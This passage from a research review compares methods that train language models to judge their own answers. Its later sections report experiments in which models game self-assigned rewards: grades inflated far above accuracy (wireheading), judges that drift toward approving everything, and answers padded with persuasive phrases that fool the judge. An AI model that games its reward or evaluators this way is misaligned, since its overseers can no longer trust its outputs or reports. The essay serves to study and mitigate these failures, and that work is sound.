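Without open-ended prompts, the model does no self-grading but still scores 35.03 in mathematics, 2.4 points above the policy with the frozen reward model. Most of the lead in mathematics therefore doesn't depend on self-grading. A more likely cause is that URPO's policy also trains on ranked answers, while the comparison policy doesn't. This supports Lu and colleagues' complaint about wasted data more than their complaint about frozen reward models.

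Without the self-graded prompts, the AlpacaEval score falls from 44.84 to 31.43. But the comparison policy also trained on open-ended prompts, and it reached 42.24 with a frozen judge. The fair estimate of what the merged set-up adds is therefore 2.6 points, the difference between 44.84 and 42.24.

Lu and colleagues report in their abstract that URPO reaches 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, but these scores come from different models. The model with 85.15 never graded its own answers in training and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. They give no RewardBench score for the model with 44.84. The model trained on a mix of rankings and open-ended prompts scored 84.70 on RewardBench, so self-grading probably did little harm to its ability to judge answers.

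The frozen reward model scored 83.55 on RewardBench, 1.6 points below URPO. URPO's lead comes from the hard chat questions, on which it scored 73.68 against the frozen model's 63.82. Lu and colleagues credit the reasoning problems for URPO's better judging, but on RewardBench's reasoning questions it scored slightly lower than the frozen model, 84.88 against 86.84.

The training in the last row is the closest to self-grading without outside preferences. It brought the model to 62.39 on RewardBench, only five points above the untrained base model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs human preference data before it can judge itself reliably. They don't report how well this model answered, so we can't tell how training on its own poor judgments affected its answers.

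Neither version of the paper measures internal consistency, although Lu and colleagues repeat the claim in the conference version's conclusion. URPO should at least sharpen the model, because it rewards answers the model scores highly. One could test this by having both trained policies score their own answers and checking how often each writes the answers it scores highly.

### Shared weights, or a judge that keeps learning

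URPO differs from its comparison policy in three ways: the judge shares the policy's weights, the judge keeps learning during the run, and the policy trains on ranked answers. Lu and colleagues used only frozen reward models in their comparisons, so their results can't distinguish the effect of sharing weights from the effect of continuing to train the judge. Comparing URPO with a separate reward model that kept training on the same labels alongside the policy would distinguish them.

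A survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, describes several judges of that kind besides *RLAnything*. RL Tango trains a verifier alongside the model that solves the problems, and the verifier learns from whether the final answers are correct. CoVerRL trains its verifier on the majority answer when no answer key exists. PEBBLE, an older method, updates its reward model from preference comparisons during training and recalculates the rewards for its stored experience after each update. These systems show that a judge can keep learning during training, but the survey's descriptions don't compare them with a merged model.

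*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests shared weights more directly. It trains Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each question. A frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and this score is the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps.

A rubric earns a reward if it helps the frozen judge tell a better answer from a worse one. The reward is 0.7 times the difference between the two scores, plus 0.3 if the rubric has a valid format. With a validly formatted rubric, if the judge gives the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.5, the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. If the judge gives both answers 0.6, the reward is 0.30.

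Nobody judges which answer in a pair is better. The main method pairs a current answer with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier and assumes that the newer one is better. If the policy is getting worse at some kind of request, the rubrics are trained to reward the decline. The researchers also make pairs in two other ways. In one, the model guesses a question from one of its own answers and then answers the guessed question, which gives a less relevant answer. In the other, the model sees the rubric before it answers, which should give a better one. The researchers say that the default run uses all three methods, but their table of variations lists the newer-against-older method alone as the main configuration, with an average of 69.3% over 12 benchmarks, and the combination of all three at 67.8%.

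When the researchers used separate models for answering and writing rubrics, the average was also 69.3%. Sharing the weights halved the memory needed and did not change the quality of the answers. It made the rubrics slightly worse, and the frozen judge scored 46.0% on *RewardBench 2* when using them, against 48.4% with two models. This is one pair of runs, and writing a rubric is not the same as giving a verdict, but the result suggests that the advantage of merging is the memory it saves.

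A second comparison tests whether it helps to keep training the rubric writer while the policy learns. Training the two in turns gave an average of 69.3%, while finishing the rubric writer's training first gave at most 68.3%. Changes to other settings moved the average by as much. For example, switching roles every 20 steps instead of every 50 gave 68.6%.

### A fixed judge with changing criteria

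The judge that scores EvoLM's answers never changes, so EvoLM still has a fixed reward model and its results are informative about staleness. Li, Xin and colleagues also trained a policy on scores from Skywork-RM-V2, a frozen reward model that doesn't use rubrics. Skywork-RM-V2 scored 86.4% on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM, but produced the worst policy, with an average of 59.7%. The researchers suggest that the policy over-optimised the reward, and that fixed criteria can't keep up with a changing policy.

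Their other results don't fit the second part of this explanation well. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics, both the rubric writer and the judge stayed fixed during training, and the policy still reached 67.5%. With rubrics from GPT-4.1, which also stayed fixed, the policy reached 66.7%. Most of the gap between the Skywork policy and EvoLM's therefore comes from something other than freezing the reward model, perhaps the use of written criteria for each question.

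Training the rubric writer raised the average score by 1.7 points over the untrained one. All of the gain came from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ (73.7% to 86.2%) and MBPP+ (58.4% to 68.5%). Scores on the other ten benchmarks were slightly lower on average. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to everyday requests, the policy scored 42.2% with trained rubrics and 45.9% with untrained ones.

During training, the rubrics shifted from naming general qualities to listing specific things to check. In one mathematics example, a trained rubric gave 80% of the marks for reaching an area of 144. The model had solved the problem while writing the rubric and put its own answer into the criteria. The share of criteria that named an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

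The frozen judge then only has to check whether two answers match, which a small model can do. For such problems, the reward measures whether the model's answer agrees with the answer in its own rubric. This is close to generator-validator agreement and has the same weakness. If the rubric contains the wrong area, the policy is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

### Training a judge without preference labels

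Unlike URPO, *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge without preference labels. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, which gives 24 verdicts per prompt. An answer's reward is its share of the wins. For example, if answers A to D win 10, 7, 5 and 2 verdicts, their rewards are 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.08.

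The judge also earns a reward for each verdict, which is +1 if the winner has more wins overall than the loser, −1 if it has fewer and 0 if they are tied. In the example, a verdict that prefers C to B earns −1, even if C is the better answer. The judge learns to agree with its own overall ranking. This is consistency in the sense of stable verdicts, which Liang and colleagues also reward in *ConsistRM*.

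The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 52.4% to 59.9% within a few dozen training steps, and the average length of the answers fell slightly. Ou and colleagues also trained versions with one part missing:

| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| None | 52.37 |
| Full method | 59.90 |
| Without the judge's reward | 54.50 |
| Without the answers' reward | 51.47 |
| Without judging pairs in both orders | 54.01 |

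Rewarding only the answers added 2.1 points, and rewarding both roles added 7.5. Ou and colleagues infer that the judge became better at evaluating answers, but they did not test its verdicts against human labels. Their section on evaluation consistency compares two outside judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. In *ConsistRM*, the same starting model gained less than one point in accuracy from learning to agree with its own majority verdict. SERL's judge may therefore have become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. That could still help, because more consistent verdicts give the policy a less noisy reward.

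In the run that did not show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, the judge developed a preference for whichever answer came second. When a judge is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its verdicts could become more consistent while their quality falls, and the reward alone would not reveal the problem.

Ou and colleagues also limit the effect of length. They count a verdict only if the two answers differ in length by less than 20%, and they give more credit to a shorter winner. A 90-token answer that beats a 100-token answer counts as 1.11 wins, while a 110-token answer that beats a 100-token answer counts as 0.91. Without this rule, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps, compared with about 600 with it.

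For comparison, they ran earlier self-improvement methods on the same model, without the human-written examples these methods normally start from. Plain self-rewarding scored 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model. Meta-rewarding, which also trains the judge, reached 54.7%. A method that rewards the model's confidence scored 52.1%, about the same as the untrained model.

### When the judge's reward ignores its verdicts

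In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a third role. It invents questions, answers them and judges both. Half of an answer's reward is the judge's score, and the other half depends on whether the answer is between the right tags, so that a program can extract it. A question's reward is the average of the judge's rating of its quality, a similar tag check, and its difficulty, which is one minus the average score of its answers. If the judge rates a question 0.9, its answers average 0.4 and it passes the tag check, the reward is (0.9 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

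Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage the model to invent questions that nobody can answer, so the method keeps only questions that the judge gives a quality score of at least 0.7. Without this filter, the average over 22 benchmarks fell from 59.87% to 56.15%, close to the untrained model's 55.33%.

The judge's reward comes only from the tag check, so any verdict in the right place earns the full reward. Nothing in this training directly teaches the model to judge correctly. When the researchers left the judge role untrained, the average was 57.24%, 2.6 points lower than when they trained all three roles. They conclude that training the judge is necessary.

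Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. Removing the format rewards lowered the average by only 0.4 points, to 59.44%. If that run also removed the judge's reward, the judge learned nothing, and the two runs should have scored about the same. Much of the difference may be variation between runs. Such variation may also explain why a model that never trained on answering still reached 57.79%. Shared weights could be the cause instead, since training on questions and verdicts also changes how the model answers.

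### When self-assigned rewards start to help

In URPO, the model's own scores don't count for the first 100 steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a delay matters. Its method, Self-Guide, trains agents on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The simulator usually gives a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

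Before each action, the model labels its progress as positive, neutral or negative and gives a short reason. It reads this assessment when it chooses the next action. For part of the training, each label also adds to the reward +0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative.

These small amounts add up over a long attempt. A shopping attempt can last 15 steps, so an agent that labels every step positive and then fails would earn 1.5, more than the 1 it would earn by succeeding with neutral labels. The same update trains the labels and the actions, so the model has a direct incentive to label its own steps positive. URPO avoids this by leaving the model's scores for its own answers out of training.

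Wang and colleagues limit this by phasing the self-reward in and out. It counts for nothing during the first 40 steps, rises to full strength by step 50, and falls back towards zero between steps 70 and 80 of the 100. On WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B had the following success rates:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulator's reward only | 32.0 |
| Labels guide the actions but earn no reward | 49.2 |
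| Labels earn a reward from the start | 39.7 |
| Labels earn a reward after the delay, without the final phase-out | 53.2 |
| Full schedule | 56.3 |

Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than not rewarding them at all. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model's early assessments are too unreliable to learn from.

Most of the benefit came from writing the assessment rather than using it as a reward. Across three models and three simulators, the assessment raised the success rate by 8.2 points on average when it only guided the actions. Also using it as a reward added another 4.1 points. The reward helped in all nine combinations of model and simulator, though by less than a point in one. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from 128 attempts and has a sampling error of up to about four points.

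Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's assessments improve during training, which URPO claims for its judge but doesn't track over time. They kept the policy from step 40 fixed and had it follow assessments from versions of the model at different stages. The policy succeeded in 18% of attempts with assessments from step 10, 25% with those from step 40, and 27% with those from step 80. The later assessments were more useful, although the gain between steps 40 and 80 is small.

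They also tried to prepare the assessments in advance, using a small model. It learned from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which rated the small model's labels after seeing how each attempt ended. The small model got better at labelling, but its labels made training unstable when used as rewards and gave no lasting gain when they only guided the actions. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the small model had learned from attempts unlike those the policy later made. This is some evidence that reward models become outdated as the policy changes. It doesn't show that merging the roles is necessary, because the experiment didn't include a separate assessor that kept learning from the policy's new attempts.

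### What the merged systems still take from outside

Four of the five systems let the model's own verdicts set part of its reward, and the fifth, EvoLM, lets the model write the marking criteria. None of them relies on the model alone:

| System | What scores the answers | What trains the judging role | Outside signals during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| URPO | Answer keys and tests, or the model's own scores | Agreement with preference rankings | Answer keys, program tests, preference rankings |
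| EvoLM | A frozen judge that applies the model's rubrics | The gap between the judge's scores for newer and older answers | The frozen judge's verdicts |
| SERL | The model's own verdicts on pairs | Agreement with its own overall ranking | The judge prompt and the length rule |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The model's own scores and tag checks | Tag checks | 967 questions from existing datasets (16 self-written ones in one version), written scoring rules |
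| Self-Guide | The simulator, plus the model's own labels for a time | The same combined reward | The simulator's verdict on each attempt |

SERL comes closest to learning without outside signals. It uses only the prompts from existing datasets, with no answer keys, preference labels or second model. Ou and colleagues describe it as free of external signals, which seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' view that human preference data is essential.

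The starting models explain much of the difference. SERL starts from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, using outside signals. Lu and colleagues started from base models and limit their conclusion to them. When they tested judging on RewardBench, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2%, and the instruction-trained version scored 78.5% before any of their own training. An instruction-trained model can improve for a while on its own verdicts because it has already learned much from outside signals.

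Even a method that uses labels can fail if the starting model is weak. When Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed. They switched to OctoThinker and concluded that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work.

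## Experiments in which self-grading goes wrong

Most of the merged systems limit how much a model can gain from grading its own answers. Researchers who left out these limits, or trained for longer, found that a model could increase its reward in several ways without giving better answers.

### A model that sets its own reward

Wireheading means raising a reward by interfering with its measurement. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend. Reward hacking also includes cases that leave the measurement alone, as when a student learns what impresses the examiner but doesn't tamper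 with the mark sheet.

The argument concerns a model that acts in rounds and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Under the argument's assumptions, one action, such as the model giving itself the top grade, is available in every round and always earns 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round.

A model that always awards itself the top grade earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any model can earn. A model that works honestly for one round and then does whatever earns the most gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Always awarding the top grade therefore earns at least 1 − r more. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

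The proof describes the best possible strategy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also doesn't show whether the answers will be good. Because the grade is the reward, nonsense and a good summary get the same reward if both get the top grade.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

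On summarisation, the self-graded Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Using the grades as the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the gap, but more than half of the gap was present without that incentive.

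The ground truth for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, so some of the 0.55 may reflect ROUGE's strictness rather than overconfidence. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since ROUGE was equally strict in each.

Grade inflation was milder on the other tasks. Self-graded models overrated their answers by about 0.20 on film reviews, and Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks make the guaranteed top grade more attractive. Part of the difference arises because grades can't exceed 1, so the gap between grade and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, which is 0.95 for Llama's summaries and 0.25 for Mistral's arithmetic.

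Ignoring the grade brought the gap close to zero, or below it, on the two tasks with clear answers. But this remedy gives up self-grading, because the reward then comes from outside. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate ignored grades to influence decisions about deployment. Their experiment doesn't test this, and they describe its scale as fairly limited.

### How group-relative rewards change the incentive

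Africa and Ting compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. If that average is 0.6 and the model gives itself 1, the answer and its grade count as 0.4 better than usual, and the update makes both more likely. URPO and several other merged systems use GRPO, which compares each answer only with others in its group. Africa and Ting didn't test GRPO, so what follows is inferred from the arithmetic.

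If a model scores four of its answers 7, 5, 6 and 6, subtracting the average gives rewards of +1, −1, 0 and 0, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it scores all four 10, every reward is zero, so a model that gives every answer the top grade gains nothing and stops learning from those prompts.

Inflating some grades more than others raises the rewards of the answers with inflated grades. Suppose each answer comes with its own grade, and its reward is that grade minus the group's average. Grades of 10, 6, 6 and 6 then give rewards of +3, −1, −1 and −1. An update that also trains the text of the grades makes the lenient grade of 10 more likely, and this can continue until every grade is 10. URPO leaves that text out of the update, which removes the direct incentive to inflate grades.

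Subtracting the mean score from each answer's score doesn't remove the incentive to use phrases that inflate the judge's scores. If a phrase raises one of four answers from 6 to 8 and the others stay at 6, the rewards are +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training then makes the phrase more common, whether or not the answer is right.

### Verdicts that drift towards yes

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at Cohere saw the first kind of inflation in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, the company's 7-billion-parameter model, to follow detailed instructions. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, a prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". An answer's reward depended on the share of checklist items the judge approved. A program could check the real constraints, so the researchers could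 measure true success without using that measure in training.

When the model judged its own answers and the same reward trained it to both answer and judge, its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving almost every item.

They give two reasons for it. A model is most likely to overrate the answers it finds easiest to write. And a policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by writing answers the judge already likes, while a model that shares its weights with the judge can also make the judge more lenient. They trained with GRPO, where equal leniency towards every answer would have left the advantages unchanged. The drift therefore probably came from uneven leniency, as in the example with one grade of 10.

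The comparison with fixed judges supports the second reason. With the untrained starting model as a fixed judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start, so a weak judge that never changed neither helped nor hurt, at least for that long. With two larger OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, as fixed judges, the scores were 82.4% and 84.0%. With the rule-based program as judge, the score was 87.2%.

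Dash and colleagues then tested remedies for the self-judging model. They trained it to judge using examples with known labels and asked for several votes on each item. They also penalized "yes" votes for answers that had failed the checklist overall but still received some approval. Later runs added replay, in which the model also learned from its own recent verdicts. An item counted as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were. Each run lasted 100 steps.

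| Training | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.56 |
| The same with replay | 76.27 |
| The same with replay and eight votes | 77.02 |

The best version gained 3.1 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of nearly two points, and the order of the middle rows could be due to chance. The collapse happened over 400 steps, so runs of 100 steps can't show that the remedies would have prevented it in the long run. The labelled examples are also an outside signal. Dash and colleagues list this among their limitations, but when they compare their method with others, they say it needs neither gold answers nor a fixed judge.

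### Answers that persuade the judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained only the answers. They gave the base version of Qwen3-4B school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After each solution, they asked the current version of the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. They sampled six solutions to each problem and subtracted the group's average from each reward.

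At first, models trained by self-grading were about as accurate as models trained on the correct answers. Across six runs, their accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. If the experiment had stopped there, its results would have been strong evidence for self-grading.

Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer many times. The model had learned to write text that led it to judge its own answers correct. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers models that predict what an environment will show an agent, describes a similar case, in which the policy adds praise of its own output to raise a judge's score. Its remedy is to take part of the reward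 from rule-based checks, which praise can't influence.

Rentschler and Roberts tried three remedies. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but knowing when accuracy peaks requires an answer key. Averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most of the judges endorsed. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think these few examples keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

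What the model learns also depends on what the judge is asked. In another experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer, and the test prompts included a random one. The model learned to justify whatever answer it saw, both when the reward came from an answer key and when the judge was asked whether the solution was correct. When the judge was asked whether the solution logically leads from the question to an answer, the model scored over 80% on the test, so self-grading worked better here than an answer key.

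### Approval without accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compares a model's judgments of its own mathematics answers with the correct answers throughout training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem and judged them, and was then trained with DPO to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the answers against a key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

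After training, the model approved 94% of its answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. It had become much more consistent by the simplest measure of generator-validator agreement, which is how often a model approves its own answers. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval didn't become inflated, so the self-judged reward caused the problem.

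The trained model's wrong answers also persuaded other judges. The figures are the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

Self-preference can't explain this, because the other judges were grading another model's answers. The accepted wrong answers were on average shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. Zhou concludes that the judges were scoring answers on plausibility.

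The gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then approval minus accuracy is (1 − a)f − am. With a = 0.20, f = 0.91 and m = 0.035, the formula gives 0.72, close to the measured average of 0.735. The gap can never exceed 1 − a. When Qwen3-4B could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% on a different set of mathematics problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. High accuracy may not be enough protection, however, because Rentschler and Roberts's model was right more than 90% of the time before it collapsed.

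A model's approval of its own answers can become inflated without training. On 120 programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each and picked the one it judged best. With one program to choose from, its approval exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20, and 27% of the chosen programs passed the tests. With 16, the gap grew to 0.59, and 29% passed. Training doesn't always cause this inflation. When Gemma-3-12B judged itself, its approval became inflated in three of five runs.

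### Making the judge answer first

Most of Zhou's remedies failed. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it when unsure left it accepting 72% of wrong answers. Training against a Llama judge still left a gap of 0.40. Rewarding only answers that all three judges in a panel accepted was even worse. After this training, the three together accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

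The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

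The conditions were also unusually favourable. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy in the restricted format, so the judge could use an ability that the policy couldn't. A policy that already answers as well as it can has no better version of itself to act as judge, and its judge would often fail on the same problems. Similarly, on programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own programs, because most of its solutions were wrong.

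The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Zhou leaves open-ended requests to future work, whereas URPO grades them with the model's own scores.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Some methods reward agreement between a model's attempts instead of asking the model to judge them. Test-time reinforcement learning samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the majority. Suppose a model is asked for Bruce Willis's real first name and answers John in six of ten attempts and Walter, the correct name, in four. John gets a reward of 1, above the average of 0.6, and Walter gets 0, so the update makes John more likely and Walter less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this kind of reward the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

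*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses which additions to GRPO keep a model's answers varied. Sampling answers more randomly changes the speed of the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A fixed-strength bonus for rare answers does prevent it, but only if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

A worked example suggests why it matters whether the bonus is added before or after the reward is divided by its standard deviation. If 63 of 64 attempts give the answer John, the standard deviation is only 0.12, and the one attempt that gives Walter has a reward of −0.98/0.12, or about −7.9. A bonus added after the division has to outweigh that figure, while a bonus added before it is also divided by 0.12 and so grows by the same factor. The bonus keeps Walter as a possible answer, but it gives the model no evidence that Walter is correct.

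### Revising without retraining

The same drift can occur when the weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays. One copy of the model scored an essay and suggested changes, another rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each essay by the same criteria, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence.

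The GPT-3.5 judge gave the rewritten essays much higher scores than people did. Human scores fell in the final round, while the judge's scores stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but human scores of its later essays rose as well.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores similar to the human ones, so the problem lay in the conversation that the writer and the judge shared. When the two saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This remedy is much easier to apply than any in the training experiments. It would probably not have helped in Zhou's, where the judge already saw each answer separately and the training itself had made the answers persuasive.

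*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested whether repeated self-criticism changes anything. In 144 sequences, three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revised their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks ten times. Without outside checks, the amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, and accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed level or declined.

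In half of the sequences, the model received a single outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact. In those sequences, the text changed 28% more in the fourth round than in the second. The amount of change doesn't show whether the text improved, and a model should also stop changing an answer once it is correct, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the revisions achieved little.

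Developers of systems that refine their own text or reasoning have mostly stopped relying on the model's criticism alone. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system of this kind bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the results of running code or looking up facts.

### Fixed reward models fail too

A policy can learn to exploit a frozen reward model, even though the reward model can't become more lenient. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a frozen reward model reached 58% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, then fell below 52% after about 120 steps while its reward jumped to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and final accuracy was 58.05%, about the same as the peak with the frozen model. In Rentschler and Roberts's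 experiments, accuracy also peaked and then declined with two of the frozen judges from other developers.

Updating a judge doesn't reliably stop reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the risk that a policy and a judge will settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a separate reward model on clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining it on the tricks that the policy had discovered didn't stop the hacking, and its accuracy on test preferences rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

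Keeping the reward model and adding penalties for specific tricks as they appeared worked better. Without the penalties, some tricks spread to most of the policy's answers, and even to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The penalties also allowed longer training and led to better answers. However, they only work against tricks that have already appeared in the policy's answers. The experiments also trained the policy on only one narrow task at a time.

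## What developers report about self-judging in their own models

Most of the models in the training experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers also train much larger models on the models' own verdicts, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Developers seldom retrain a model without one part of the method to measure that part's effect, so their technical reports are better evidence of what they do than of why it works.

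### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method for making a helpful chatbot harmless without asking people which of two answers is less harmful. The method replaces those human labels with a list of written principles, called the constitution.

The policy first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and repeating this made the answers progressively less harmful. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and a language model chooses the one that fits the principles better, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Lecture slides by Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, give "Is the answer encouraging violence?" as an example of a principle. If a user asks how to get a noisy neighbour to move out, and one answer suggests threats while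 the other suggests writing to the landlord, the judge should choose the second. Anthropic trains a preference model, its name for a reward model, on these choices and then uses it to score the policy's answers.

The method therefore removes one set of human labels but keeps the separate reward model. Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter assistant still learned to be helpful from human comparisons. The judge doesn't have to be the model being trained. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a follow-up from Anthropic, describes the judge as "another language model".

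Unusually for a developer, Anthropic compared a model trained on AI harmlessness labels with one trained on human labels, and crowdworkers found the first at least as harmless. This is evidence that a model's judgments of harmlessness can replace people's. Because both models were trained with a preference model as the reward model, the comparison doesn't test whether a policy can be trained without one.

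The researchers also tested how well language models judge answers without training on preferences. They compared pretrained models' choices between pairs of answers with those of preference models trained on human labels. The trend suggested that pretrained models with more than 52 billion parameters would do about as well as the preference models. Reasoning step by step before choosing improved the pretrained models' judgments.

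The content of the principles also mattered. In the follow-up, Anthropic trained a preference model to discourage a specific set of problematic traits. It did significantly better on tests for those traits than preference models trained on human feedback or with the earlier constitutional method. Whoever chooses the principles still has a lot of control over what the model learns, even without labeling any answers.

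### How Claude ranks its own character

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a variant in which Claude carries out nearly all the steps. Anthropic first used it on Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Staff wrote the traits as first-person statements, for example that Claude likes to look at things from many perspectives but isn't afraid to disagree with views it thinks are unethical.

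The training has four steps:

1. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
2. Anthropic shows Claude the traits, and Claude writes several responses to each message.
3. Claude ranks its own responses by how well they fit the traits.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model on the resulting data.

Anthropic still uses a separate reward model, which it trains on Claude's rankings. It doesn't disclose which version of Claude does the ranking, whether it repeats the ranking as Claude changes, or how it combines this preference model with its other rewards.

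Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, gave a similar account in an interview reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. She compared the method to constitutional AI "without any human data". No human data is used for the individual responses, but the written traits are an outside signal. The traits probably also explain how Claude can learn from its own rankings. Claude writes and ranks responses with the list of traits in its prompt, and training then teaches it to behave that way without the list. Anthropic adds that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list, so people give feedback on the traits instead of the answers.

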